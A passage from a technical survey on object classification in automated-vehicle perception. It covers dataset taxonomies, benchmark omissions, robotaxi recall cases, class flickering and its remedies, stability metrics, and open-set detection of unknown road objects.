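The three newer datasets agree that a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, but they disagree about how to label the bicycle. Argoverse's *Sensor Dataset* guide, for example, reserves "bicyclist" for someone "actively riding". *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reprints Waymo's rules for pedestrians, under which annotators leave a pushed bicycle out of the person's box. Waymo also has no boxed class for a bicycle without a rider, so the bicycle gets no box at all. A detector that learned these labels perfectly would report a person about half a metre wide when the obstacle is nearly two metres long.

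The data-labelling company Scale AI does the opposite in its rules for annotators. Its "Pedestrian with Object" class uses a single box for both the person and the bicycle. The class also includes wheelchair users and people on scooters and skateboards. But the next entry, "Wheeled Pedestrian", also includes people on skateboards and non-motorised scooters, so two annotators could follow the rules carefully and still label the same skateboarder differently.

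Some classes clearly fail the test of equal treatment. Argoverse's "wheeled device" ranges from skateboards to golf carts. Waymo counts riders of electric kick scooters as pedestrians, although these scooters can easily travel at 15 mph, about five times walking pace. The more recent *Mixed Signals* dataset (2025) gives e-scooters and similar devices their own class. Argoverse's "animal" class covers animals large enough to affect traffic, except those that fit its cat, dog or horse categories. But only "dog" is among the 30 classes, so a horse on the road apparently has no label.

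Under Waymo's rules, annotators also leave an object unlabeled if they can't tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. This keeps guesses out of the training data, but it also removes examples near the boundary the classifier has to learn. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, 2024) found that a pedestrian detector scored better when trained without highly ambiguous examples. It adds that removing them safely requires understanding the dataset and the class, since the remaining data may no longer represent everyone on the road. If the ambiguous examples are disproportionately people with wheelchairs, prams or large loads, the average score could improve while detection of those people gets worse.

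### What the benchmark score leaves out

Annotators label more classes than most benchmarks score. Caesar and colleagues reduced nuScenes from 23 classes to ten for the detection task. They merged adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian", and rigid and articulated buses into "bus". They dropped wheelchairs, strollers, personal mobility devices, animals, debris, movable objects such as bins, bicycle racks, ambulances and police vehicles.

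The nuScenes detection benchmark merges similar classes and leaves out those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, because a detector can't learn much from so few examples and a score based on them would be noisy. The dataset has 503 annotations of wheelchairs, 395 of personal mobility devices and 1,072 of strollers, according to the data card *NuScenes Dataset*. The effect is still odd for safety, because a research team can top the leaderboard with a detector that never finds a wheelchair user. A detector that reports a wheelchair user as a pedestrian gets no credit for it, because the benchmark has no matching pedestrian.

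KITTI scores only three of its classes: cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's *3D Detection* page for the Waymo Open Dataset lists the required overlap between a detector's box and the annotator's box as 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. It lists no figure for signs.

Argoverse 2 goes furthest in the other direction. Wilson and colleagues looked for scenes with rare objects, and the *3D Object Detection* task scores 26 of the 30 classes, including wheelchairs and strollers. The four unscored classes are animals, rail vehicles, portable traffic lights on trailers, and "official signalers", the people with authority to direct traffic.

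Researchers choose between methods by their benchmark scores, which don't show whether a method does badly on a class the benchmark omits. A benchmark doesn't determine how a commercial vehicle drives, though, and a company can label wheelchair users in its own data.

### Objects made of two parts

A box with one label suits an object that moves as a unit. Two robotaxi recalls concern vehicles that did not.

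On 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the defect notice it filed with NHTSA, the car's automated driving system (ADS) detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The bus moved into the car's lane, where its rear section hid the front, and then slowed down. The ADS wrongly inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. Nobody was hurt.

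Cruise's software correctly classified the bus as one that could bend, a distinction that the nuScenes benchmark drops, and used the front section to predict where the rear would be. A coarser system that treated the bus as one rigid vehicle would have had only the visible rear to go on, and would probably have braked sooner. But it would do worse when a bus turns, because the two sections then point in different directions. Cruise needed to keep the distinction and give more weight to the section its sensors could see. It updated all 300 affected systems within two days. The company reported that it had no other collision from this cause in over a million driverless miles, and that its simulations showed a repeat was very unlikely even in similar conditions.

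Waymo's case began on 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, when a tow truck was driving straight along a shared centre turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup was angled partly into the next lane to the right, where a Waymo vehicle came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

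Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. The pickup's rearmost axle had a large steering angle, so the pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck and did not follow in its track. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) calls this a "persistent orientation mismatch". Neither account gives the path the software predicted or the class it assigned.

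A mismatch of this kind can mislead a predictor because vehicles normally move in the direction they point. Suppose a pickup hangs at 20 degrees to the road while the tow truck pulls it along at 10 metres per second. A predictor that assumed the pickup was moving the way it pointed would place it, two seconds later, almost 7 metres to the side of its real path. The angle and speed are invented, and Waymo's predictor may have gone wrong in another way.

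The test of equal treatment suggests that a pickup on a tow hook should not be in the same class as a pickup with a driver. The towed pickup looks like an ordinary vehicle but moves like a trailer, which Argoverse defines as a non-motorised vehicle behind a motorised one. It is probably better to keep separate boxes for the pickup and the truck towing it and record a relation between them, so that the planner receives "pickup, attached to the truck ahead". Adding a class for towed vehicles, and then another for vehicles towed backwards, would soon make the list unmanageable.

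The same idea suits people who are pushing or carrying something. *Pedestrians With Objects* (Bagwell, Das and O'Neal, 2021), a patent application for the robotaxi company Zoox, describes software that links a pedestrian to an object such as a stroller, cart or umbrella. The person is still classed as a pedestrian, and the vehicle can also allow for the size of the load. The application doesn't show that Zoox's vehicles use this method or that it works well.

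### Which road users detectors miss more often

Detectors do badly on rare classes even when a benchmark includes them. Wilson and colleagues trained a standard lidar detector on the 26 scored classes of Argoverse 2. It performed poorly on wheelchairs, strollers, dogs and wheeled devices, despite what they considered a significant amount of training data. Each scored class has at least 6,000 boxes, but annotators drew ten boxes a second around each object in 15-second scenes. An object that stays in view throughout therefore produces 150 boxes, so 6,000 could come from as few as 40 objects. By the same reasoning, the 503 wheelchair annotations in nuScenes, made at two a second in 20-second scenes, could come from as few as 13 wheelchairs.

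Low scores can be misleading, though. In nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues measured average precision, a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it makes false reports. Their lidar detector scored 68.4 on cars, 59.7 on pedestrians and only 1.1 on bicycles. When they counted only objects on roads and sidewalks, the bicycle score rose to 30. They attribute the difference to parked bicycles partly hidden by other objects. The original score is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector finds people riding in traffic.

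Children and adults usually share a class, so the score for that class doesn't show whether a detector misses children more often. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, first released in 2023 by Xinyue Li and colleagues, tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images, to which the team added labels for age, gender and skin tone. The detectors missed children more often than adults, by about 20 percentage points, presumably in part because children are smaller and fill fewer pixels.

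The evidence on skin tone is weaker. In 2019, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, by Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern, reported that detectors performed worse on pedestrians with darker skin. Annotators sorted pedestrians in a large dataset of dashboard images into lighter and darker groups, and the paper found that neither time of day nor partly hidden bodies explained the difference. The first version of Li's paper also reported a gap, of about 7.5 percentage points, and put it in the title. The revised version has a different title, gives age as the main finding, and does not include an overall skin-tone gap in its headline results. The study had only 3,513 skin-tone labels, against 20,115 for age, because annotators often can't judge the skin tone of a small figure in a street image.

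All these studies tested research detectors that use camera images. A robotaxi with lidar has a second source of data that doesn't depend on daylight or on how skin looks in a photograph. In nuScenes, average precision at night fell by 36 per cent for a lidar detector and by 55 and 58 per cent for two camera detectors. The size of any gap in a commercial vehicle is unknown, but the age gap seems more likely to persist than the skin-tone gap because a small body also returns fewer laser points.

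More training data does not always help someone who moves unusually. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, has described testing several learned models for automated vehicles at a simulated intersection with the example of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have driven on and run her over. The developers expected training on more images of people in wheelchairs to fix this. When Treviranus tested the models again after that training, they made the same decision with greater confidence.

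This anecdote includes no published data and names no systems, so it can't show how common the problem is. But the mechanism is plausible. Most wheelchair users travel in the direction they face, and a model trained on more of them will predict that direction more confidently. A "wheelchair" class would put this woman in more danger if the software assumed a typical path for it. She would be safer with a predictor that gave priority to her measured movement.

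Separate labels for small groups are still useful for measurement. A developer can train a single pedestrian class, have the vehicle treat everyone in it with the caution a child requires, and report separately how often the vehicle fails to detect children. nuScenes already has these labels because annotators marked children separately before Caesar and colleagues merged them with adults.

### Many classes, few classes, or both

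A long list of classes lets the vehicle make more specific predictions but leaves fewer training examples for each class, so researchers often merge classes. For its experiments on Waymo's data, *Unsupervised 3D Perception with 2D Vision-Language Distillation for Autonomous Driving* (2023) combined pedestrians and cyclists into one class of vulnerable road users, which had about as many labels as the vehicle class. This is reasonable for a detection experiment, but a planner that received only "vulnerable road user" would again face the problem of distinguishing riders from people pushing bicycles.

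Longer lists also create more boundaries. A classifier with $n$ classes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs it could confuse, or 6 pairs for four classes, 45 for ten and 325 for 26. Most pairs are easy to tell apart, such as a bus and a dog. But a wheelchair user, a person with a stroller and a person with a shopping cart can look very similar from 80 metres away.

A hierarchical taxonomy avoids some of this trade-off by arranging the known classes in a tree. "Road user" might divide into "vehicle" and "vulnerable road user". "Vulnerable road user" might then divide into "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and "pedestrian" into adults on foot, wheelchair users and people pushing bicycles. The classifier scores the most specific classes, and each broader class's score is the sum of the scores of the most specific classes under it. The software then reports the most specific class whose score passes a threshold.

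Suppose the classifier scores a distant figure as adult on foot 0.34, wheelchair user 0.27, person pushing a bicycle 0.21, cyclist 0.12 and vehicle 0.06. A flat taxonomy with the highest-score rule would output "adult on foot", which has about a one in three chance of being right if the scores are accurate. With a threshold of 0.7, the hierarchical system would output "pedestrian", which scores 0.82, the sum of the first three classes. As the vehicle gets closer, a specific class may pass the threshold and allow a better prediction. The hierarchy also helps training, because the few hundred wheelchair examples count as pedestrian examples too.

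The designer has to define a safe response for every level of the tree, including the broad ones. The response to "pedestrian" must suit a wheelchair user rolling downhill as well as an adult standing still. A broad class has the same drawbacks as a merged class, but the vehicle relies on it only while it is unsure which narrower class applies.

The tree also has to group road users by behaviour, and the right branch isn't always obvious. ASAM is a standards body whose OpenSCENARIO format describes traffic for simulated driving tests. In 2019, someone asked on its issue tracker why the format treated wheelchairs as pedestrians and not as vehicles. ASAM's *Categorization of wheelchairs* (2019) records the argument that wheelchairs have wheels and turn faster than cars, but move less freely than people on foot. The questioner asked whether road users were supposed to be classified by how they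 move or by where they are usually found, on the road or the sidewalk. ASAM closed the issue two months later as "WONTFIX".

A hierarchy helps most when the classifier confuses classes on neighbouring branches. It would have helped much less in Tempe, where the software switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Those classes would probably be on separate main branches of any sensible hierarchy, and the only label covering all three would have given the planner almost no information about where Herzberg was going.

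## Class flickering: when an object's label keeps changing

Class flickering occurs when a perception system keeps changing the class it assigns to the same object. It can happen even with a good taxonomy, because the system classifies each object again with every new set of sensor data, often ten or more times a second, and the results can differ, as they did for Herzberg in Tempe.

Other tracking faults can look much like class flickering on a screen. If a system loses a track, it stops adding new detections to the object's record and later starts a new one. If it swaps the identities of two nearby objects, each record continues with the other object's positions. A detection can also come and go, which *Albireo* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in video, calls "detector flicker". The object's score falls below the threshold for a frame, perhaps because of blur or a partial obstruction,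 and the object drops out of the output. The system may then delete the track and need several new detections before it reports the object again. *Albireo* keeps an established track through at most two missed detections in a row.

These faults are hard to tell apart even in recorded data. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) ran an image detector on six KITTI frames spanning 0.2 seconds. The object they numbered 2 was labelled a cyclist in the first two frames, then a pedestrian, a cyclist, a pedestrian and a cyclist again. The researchers note that some objects in the sequence are not tracked correctly, and the box widths suggest that only the first "pedestrian" was a change of label. That box is 213 pixels wide, much like the cyclist boxes before and after it. The second is only 107 pixels wide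 and matches a narrower box, apparently around the rider alone, that the detector also drew in the neighbouring frames, so the number 2 had probably moved from the wider box to the narrower one.

Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, found that 2.1 per cent of tracked objects in a large dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft changed class at least once. Most switched between "unknown" and a named class, but 14,500 switched from one named class to another. A car in the middle of an intersection was relabelled as a pedestrian, and a person waiting to cross right beside the vehicle was relabelled as a car, so distance from the sensors can't be the only cause.

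### Why the label changes

When two classes have nearly equal scores, almost any disturbance can change which one scores higher. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition on a small in-car computer, lists motion blur, partial obstruction, oncoming headlights and slight shifts in the detector's box as examples. The label on a partly hidden sign can alternate between two similar classes for several seconds.

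When an object lies between classes, its class scores stay nearly tied for longer. If a person is pushing a bicycle, the wheels and frame may dominate the view from one angle and the person's legs from another, so the scores change as the vehicle approaches and its view changes.

Sensors can also produce conflicting results, so the system needs a rule for choosing between them. According to the NTSB, Uber's software prioritised some tracking methods over others and took into account how recent each observation was. Under a scheme like this, the label can change because a different source takes priority, even if every source's output stays the same.

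The camera's movement seems to matter less. Jamwal (2026), in *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion*, measured the share of pixels that changed label between successive sampled frames of drone video. In one scene, it was between 16 and 29 per cent, depending on the model. Some of these changes occur only because the drone has moved and the same pixel covers a different patch of ground. But when Jamwal corrected for the movement across five scenes, the average rate for one model only fell from 30 to 26 per cent. The videos show mostly static scenery from the air, so these rates are weak evidence about road users.

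### What a changing label does to prediction

Suppose, as Uber's software did, that a system discards an object's tracking history whenever its class changes. If the class changes with probability $p$ from each frame to the next, independently each time, the chance that $n$ frames in a row all have the same label is

$$(1-p)^{n-1}$$

| Chance of a change per frame | Five frames with one label | Ten frames with one label |
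|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

At ten frames a second, ten frames cover 0.9 seconds. With $p = 0.2$, the system would have that much history only about one time in eight.

A short history of positions gives a poor estimate of speed. In an idealised calculation, if each measured position has a random error of about 10 centimetres, two positions 0.1 seconds apart give a speed with a typical error of 1.4 metres per second, which is as large as walking speed. If the positions are 0.9 seconds apart, the error falls to about 0.16 metres per second.

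Real label changes are probably not independent, though. Ivanovic and colleagues tried to remove them from the Lyft data by replacing each label with the most common one in a half-second window, but this corrected only 1 to 3 per cent of cases because most wrong labels lasted too long for such a short window to correct. A long-lasting wrong label erases the history only once, after which the system can rebuild it. The harm comes instead from the system predicting that the object will behave like the wrong class.

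A system can also lose an object's history this way without an explicit rule to discard it. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes a tracker that adds a detection to a track only if both have the same class. If a person's label changes, the new detections can't extend the old track, which ends if the original label is missing for more than two of the tracker's half-second steps. The person's estimated velocity also becomes less accurate, because the tracker calculates it from the track. The tracker always treats traffic cones and barriers as stationary, so it would assign a speed of zero to a walking person it mislabelled as a cone.

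Designers have a good reason to let an object's class influence tracking. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever it treats as less noisy. *CANMOT* (Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram, 2026) replaces the usual single noise setting with separate ones for each class, which substantially reduced identity swaps on nuScenes. But a wrong label then also gives the tracker the wrong noise setting.

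### Keeping the history when the label changes

The most direct remedy is to store each object's past positions and keep them when its class changes, as Uber did after the crash. This needs almost no extra computing. The main risk is that a new label sometimes means the track has jumped to a different object, which makes the old positions misleading. A designer can guard against that by checking whether the new position fits the old movement. For example, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second can't move three metres in a tenth of a second.

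*IMM-MOT* (2025) also makes the motion model less dependent on the class. An earlier tracker sorted classes into two groups by how they move. Because the same object can change how it moves, *IMM-MOT* runs several motion models at once within each track and gives more weight to those that fit the latest measurements. For a person pushing a bicycle across a road, a model that fits steady sideways movement would soon get the most weight, regardless of the label.

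Measured movement can't entirely replace the class label, because a person standing at the kerb has no movement to measure until they step out. The system therefore still needs a reasonably stable label.

### Adding up the evidence over time

Instead of choosing a new label from each frame alone, a system can combine the evidence from all of them. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly one frame favours "pedestrian" over "bicycle". A ratio of 1.5 means the sensor data would be 1.5 times as probable if the object were a pedestrian, and a ratio below 1 favours "bicycle". Bayes' rule multiplies the odds so far by each new ratio:

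$$O_t = O_{t-1} \times L_t$$

In this invented example, the odds start out even.

| Frame | Likelihood ratio | Label from this frame alone | Accumulated odds | Probability of pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | Pedestrian | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.8 | Bicycle | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.6 | Pedestrian | 1.92 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.7 | Bicycle | 1.34 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 1.5 | Pedestrian | 2.02 | 0.67 |

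The frame-by-frame label changes four times, but the accumulated odds stay above 1 throughout, so the filtered label is "pedestrian" in every frame.

The calculation assumes that each frame provides independent evidence. In practice, neighbouring frames share the same shadow or awkward viewing angle, so their evidence partly overlaps and the filter becomes too confident. The calculation also assumes that an object's true class never changes, but a cyclist can get off and push the bike.

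A filter like this can be slow to correct a mistake. Suppose a bad viewing angle makes 20 frames in a row favour "bicycle" by a factor of 1.5, then the view improves and every later frame favours "pedestrian" by the same factor. The filter needs 20 good frames to get back to even odds. At ten frames a second that takes two seconds, in which a vehicle at 30 mph covers 27 metres.

The designer can shorten this delay by making older evidence count for less. One way is to raise the previous odds to a power $\lambda$ below 1 before multiplying:

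$$O_t = O_{t-1}^{\lambda} \times L_t$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$, "pedestrian" becomes the leading label after four good frames, or about 5 metres of travel. In the five-frame example, the odds still never fall below 1.08, so the label remains steady there too. However, a short run of bad frames can now overturn a correct label more easily. The objection is therefore serious for a filter with unlimited memory, but much weaker for one with a short memory.

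### Requiring a margin before switching

A system can also use hysteresis, which means keeping an established label until the evidence for a new one is clearly stronger. Mishra and colleagues built this into their sign-recognition system, which stores the last five classifications of each tracked sign. The system locks a label that appears at least three times in those five with high enough average confidence. To replace it, a different label must also appear often enough and beat the locked label's average confidence by a set margin.

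In tests on night-time video from Indian roads, an object's label changed between consecutive observations 0.69 per cent of the time with both voting and locking, and accuracy was 75.3 per cent. Without locking, the label changed 2.23 per cent of the time and accuracy fell to 65.2 per cent, barely above the 64.8 per cent from classifying each frame separately.

One variant skipped the vote and locked the first label that had high confidence. Its labels changed less often than those of the version without locking, but its accuracy was only 62.6 per cent, lower than with no memory. Mishra and colleagues explain that it locked in momentary mistakes and blocked legitimate changes.

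Locking doesn't improve every system either. Adding the same tracking, stabilising and filtering rules to another sign detector lowered its accuracy from 72.9 to 67.0 per cent. Part of the loss came from rules other than locking, such as one that relabels small advertisements as "unknown", so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

Road users would be a harder case than signs because their class can change, as when a cyclist dismounts and becomes a pedestrian. The system ignores "unknown" results once it has locked in a named class. That may be sensible for a sign in the rain, but for a road user, a run of "unknown" results could be the first indication that the original label was wrong. The system also needs time to collect observations. In a road trial at up to 71 km/h, it sometimes failed to gather enough before a briefly visible sign had passed, and a person stepping out from behind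 a van may be visible for even less time.

These drawbacks are easier to accept if the vehicle doesn't need the label to respond immediately. A vehicle that predicts a person's path from their measured movement can brake for them before the filter settles on a label.

### Planning for several classes at once

A planner can use class probabilities instead of waiting for a single label. Ivanovic and colleagues built a path predictor that receives the probabilities of all the classes along with the object's past movement. They tested it on data from automated vehicles in Tokyo, where the class probabilities were often quite uncertain. Over three seconds, its predictions were off by 0.65 metres on average, compared with 0.69 metres for a version that received only the most likely class and 0.75 metres for an established predictor that assumed perfect classification.

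The average gain is small, presumably because most objects are easy to classify. The Tokyo classifier was right about 97 per cent of the time on a separate test set. The gain can be much larger in individual cases. For one vehicle whose class was very uncertain, using all the probabilities reduced the average error by 1.9 metres and the error at the end of the prediction by 3.9 metres.

The method also needs probabilities that reflect the classifier's uncertainty. In the Lyft data, the classifier gave nearly all the probability to one class even for objects whose label switched, so the other classes added almost no information. The average error there was 0.43 metres with all the probabilities and 0.44 metres with only the top class.

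The planner then has to choose an action that makes sense for more than one possible path. Contingency planning does this with a plan that branches later, depending on what the other road user does. *RACP* (2024) applies this to junctions where another driver may turn or go straight. In *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023), a simulated vehicle meets a jaywalking pedestrian who may go left or right. If a single plan must be safe in both cases, the vehicle slows down sharply, because the two possible paths block both sides of the road. With a branching plan, the vehicle creeps forward at first, because the plan relies on getting more information about the pedestrian's intention.

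Both papers deal with uncertain intentions, but the same method could handle uncertain classes. *DeepSemanticHPPC* (2020) does something similar for a robot when the type of ground ahead is uncertain. It sorts the ground into safe, unsafe and unclear areas, then plans several candidate paths through different unclear areas.

A vehicle could slow gently while an object's label is uncertain, so that it can still either stop or carry on. In another idealised calculation, a vehicle travelling at 30 mph brakes at 2 metres per second squared for one second, which brings its speed down to about 11.4 metres per second. The distance it needs to stop at 7 metres per second squared falls from 12.8 to 9.3 metres, and it has also travelled a metre less than it would have at constant speed. If the object turns out to be a cyclist staying in their lane, the vehicle can speed up again at the same rate, having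 lost about 0.15 seconds. One such delay is minor, but a vehicle that slowed for every uncertain label would annoy its passengers and the drivers behind it.

### Run-time checks

Developers can detect flickering automatically, without knowing an object's true class. If a label goes from "pedestrian" to "bicycle" and back within half a second, at least one of the labels was almost certainly wrong. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) turned this idea into a general tool. A model assertion is a short piece of code that checks a model's inputs and outputs for likely errors. For a consistency check, the developer specifies how to identify an object, which of its attributes should stay the same, and how quickly it may appear or disappear. The tool then generates the checks and can propose a correction, by default the object's most common label.

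Kang and colleagues wrote each assertion in at most 60 lines of code. When they inspected 50 random alerts from each, between 88 and 100 per cent pointed to real errors by the model. The model had made some of these errors with very high confidence, so a monitor that flags only low-confidence outputs would miss them. They also retrained a vehicle detector on 1,000 video frames with automatic corrections, and its average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels.

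These results are only indirect evidence about class flickering. The "flicker" check in the video tests looked for boxes that vanish and return, which is detector flicker. The closest test of a changing label used medical data, where a check raised an alert whenever a heart-rhythm classifier switched from one class to another and back within 30 seconds. The team inspected 50 of these alerts, and all were correct. The tests don't show how many errors the checks missed. The team didn't use the flicker check on nuScenes, because two labelled frames a second are too few to catch rapid changes.

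### Writing stability down as a requirement

A developer who wants to test for flickering systematically needs an exact statement of what the system must not do. Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose the requirement that a new object receives a class within one second and then keeps it until it disappears. They express such rules in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds at different times. In slightly simplified form, the second half of the requirement is

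$$\Box\,\forall i@x.\Big(C(i)>0 \Rightarrow \Box\,\forall j.\big((j=i \wedge \mathcal{F}>x)\Rightarrow C(j)=C(i)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\Box$ means "from now on, always", $C$ is an object's class (0 if it has none yet), $x$ is the frame in which the rule picks out object $i$, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the number of a later frame. In words, once an object has a class, every later detection with the same identity must have that class too. A program can check this on recorded data, and the six KITTI frames fail the check. For systems that can't meet a rule this strict, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring the correct class in at least four frames out of five.

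The strict rule has gaps. It depends on tracking each object under the correct identity, so it would also count the probable mix-up in the KITTI frames as a change of class. It forbids the correct change from cyclist to pedestrian when a cyclist dismounts. A system that labeled Herzberg a vehicle in every frame would have satisfied it. A stability requirement is therefore useful only alongside an accuracy requirement, and perhaps a limit on how far the predicted path may jump when the label changes.

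In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) avoid using labels in the monitor because they consider converting sensor data into discrete statements brittle. Their rules apply directly to embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent the scene. So far they have tested this on robots handling objects, not on vehicles.

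### Measuring stability

The simplest measure is the flip rate that Mishra and colleagues used, which is the share of consecutive observations in which a tracked object's label changes. A system that always gives an object the same wrong label has a perfect flip rate of zero. Objects seen only briefly can also make a system look better than it is. In Jamwal's drone data, the average agreement between labels for the same small patch of space was 0.957 out of 1, but the average patch had only about 1.5 observations, and a patch seen only once automatically scores 1. Mishra and colleagues leave out tracks with fewer than five observations for this reason.

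Research on the stability of 3D detectors mostly concerns boxes and confidence scores. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, proposed a Stability Index that compares a detector's output for the same object in consecutive frames:

$$SI = SI_c \times \frac{SI_l + SI_e + SI_h}{3}$$

The index's four terms measure how steady the confidence, location, size and heading are. It has no term for class, but unsteady bounding boxes cause similar problems. In one example, a shaking box around a stationary vehicle led to a prediction that the vehicle was about to merge into traffic.

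Wang and colleagues tested eleven detectors on Waymo's dataset. In their figures for vehicles, more accurate detectors tended to be more stable, with a correlation of about 0.83, although the paper reports no evident correlation between accuracy and stability. The most accurate detector ranked only seventh in stability. CenterPoint, a widely used detector, scored 80.5 out of 100 for stability on vehicles but only 68.4 on both pedestrians and cyclists.

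They then trained CenterPoint further with a penalty for making different errors on the same object at different moments. Its stability for vehicles rose to as much as 86.0, and its accuracy improved slightly. For pedestrians, stability rose from 68.4 to 73.1 when the training compared frames up to 16 steps apart, but accuracy fell from 69.5 to 67.8. A milder version, which compared only altered copies of the same frame, raised pedestrian stability to 71.9 and accuracy to 70.2, so it seems the better choice for pedestrians, the people most at risk.

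More recent detectors use several frames from the start. *DetAny4D* (2025) processes streaming video, and its boxes vary 10 to 30 per cent less over time than those of leading single-frame detectors. The paper doesn't report how steady the detector's labels are.

Monitoring a detector for errors while the vehicle drives is still difficult, even with several frames. *TRIM* (2026) checks the internal activity of a lidar detector for signs of missed objects. It did better than single-frame monitors, but when set to catch 95 per cent of the failures, it also raised an alarm in about 76 per cent of the cases where nothing was wrong.

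## Unknown objects: detecting what has no class

A consistent label is of little use if the taxonomy has no class for the object. Mattresses, fallen ladders and stray horses turn up on roads, and no list of classes covers everything that could end up in a lane. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) cites an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimate that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014.

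### Three meanings of "unknown"

Engineers use the word "unknown" for three different outcomes.

Some taxonomies have an explicit "other" class, and the planner receives a box and a position with that label. The software in the Tempe crash labeled Herzberg "other" for part of the timeline, when it had her position but treated her as stationary.

A detector can also locate an object but leave it unclassified when no known class fits well enough. The planner still receives a box and a position, and the designer can decide how the vehicle should respond to the object.

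In the worst case, the detector classifies an unknown object as background and reports nothing. Ordinary training encourages this because it counts everything outside the annotators' boxes as background. If mattresses appear in the training images without boxes, the detector learns to ignore them. The planner then receives no detection of the object, so no rule about how to treat unknown objects can help.

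Lidar software that labels every point has the same problem in another form, because it also sorts the background into classes, such as road. *Lidar Panoptic Segmentation in an Open World* (2024) criticises earlier work for assuming that annotators had labelled these background classes completely. That assumption rules out the possibility, present on real roads, that some points classed as background belong to unknown objects.

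A detector may also mistake a strange object for a familiar one, which is an ordinary misclassification. Nekrasov and colleagues found that the lidar models they tested often labelled strange objects as ordinary parts of the scene, with high confidence.

### Scoring how poorly an object fits the known classes

Open-set detection methods find objects outside the trained classes and mark them as unknown. Marking an object as unknown when its highest class score is low is unreliable, because the softmax formula makes the scores add up to 1 even when no class fits. Suppose a detector trained only on vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists gives a sofa the raw numbers 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the sofa looks like a fairly probable vehicle. Raw numbers of −3, −4 and −5 would be a sign that no class fits, but softmax turns them into the same scores.

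Some methods therefore go back to the raw numbers. A common measure is the energy:

$$E = -\ln\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

It is −2.4 for the first set of numbers and 2.6 for the second, and a higher value means a less familiar object.

Other methods use the activity inside the network. Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, added a small module called NAN-SPOT to an existing image detector. The detector had learned the 80 classes of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. It proposes many boxes per image, and for each box its last hidden layer holds a list of numbers $z_1, \dots, z_d$. NAN-SPOT first calculates the "negative-aware norm" of that list:

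$$\|z\|_{\text{NAN}} = \frac{\sum_i |z_i|}{\text{number of } z_i \text{ above } 0}$$

The norm is high when a few units are strongly active and the rest are inactive. The list (0, 0, 3, 5) has a norm of 4, while (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same total but a norm of 2. Real objects tend to have a higher norm than background, whether or not the detector was trained on their class.

The norm is also high for small fragments and for boxes along the image edge. A second step therefore combines the norm with the highest class score, the size of the box and its distance from the edge to produce an "objectness" score, an estimate of whether the box contains a real object of any kind. The software reports a known class if the class score is high, "unknown" if the class score is low but objectness is high, and background otherwise.

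Zhang and colleagues tested NAN-SPOT on 890 photographs in which they had labelled 1,853 unknown objects by hand. It detected 39.2 per cent of these objects and marked them as unknown (its unknown recall), compared with 9.6 to 37.6 per cent for four earlier methods. It mistook unknown objects for known ones 308 times, compared with 881 to 4,131 times for the other methods. Its module trained in about a minute, while the others needed at least 140 hours.

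The recall figure is an average over increasingly strict standards for how well the box fits, so some of the missing 61 per cent are badly drawn boxes rather than complete misses. The norm contributes little, since recall without it was 37.4 per cent, about level with the best earlier methods. The existing detector and the few hundred training images with labelled unknowns must therefore account for most of the result. The test photographs show general everyday scenes. The paper includes only a few example pictures of road scenes, in which the module detects traffic barriers that other methods missed.

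Labelling unknown objects still requires deciding what an object is. Zhang and colleagues removed pictures such as one of a bowl of soup because annotators couldn't agree on whether each piece of vegetable counted as an object. A pile of rubble or a leafy branch on the road raises a similar question.

### Coarse labels for unknown objects

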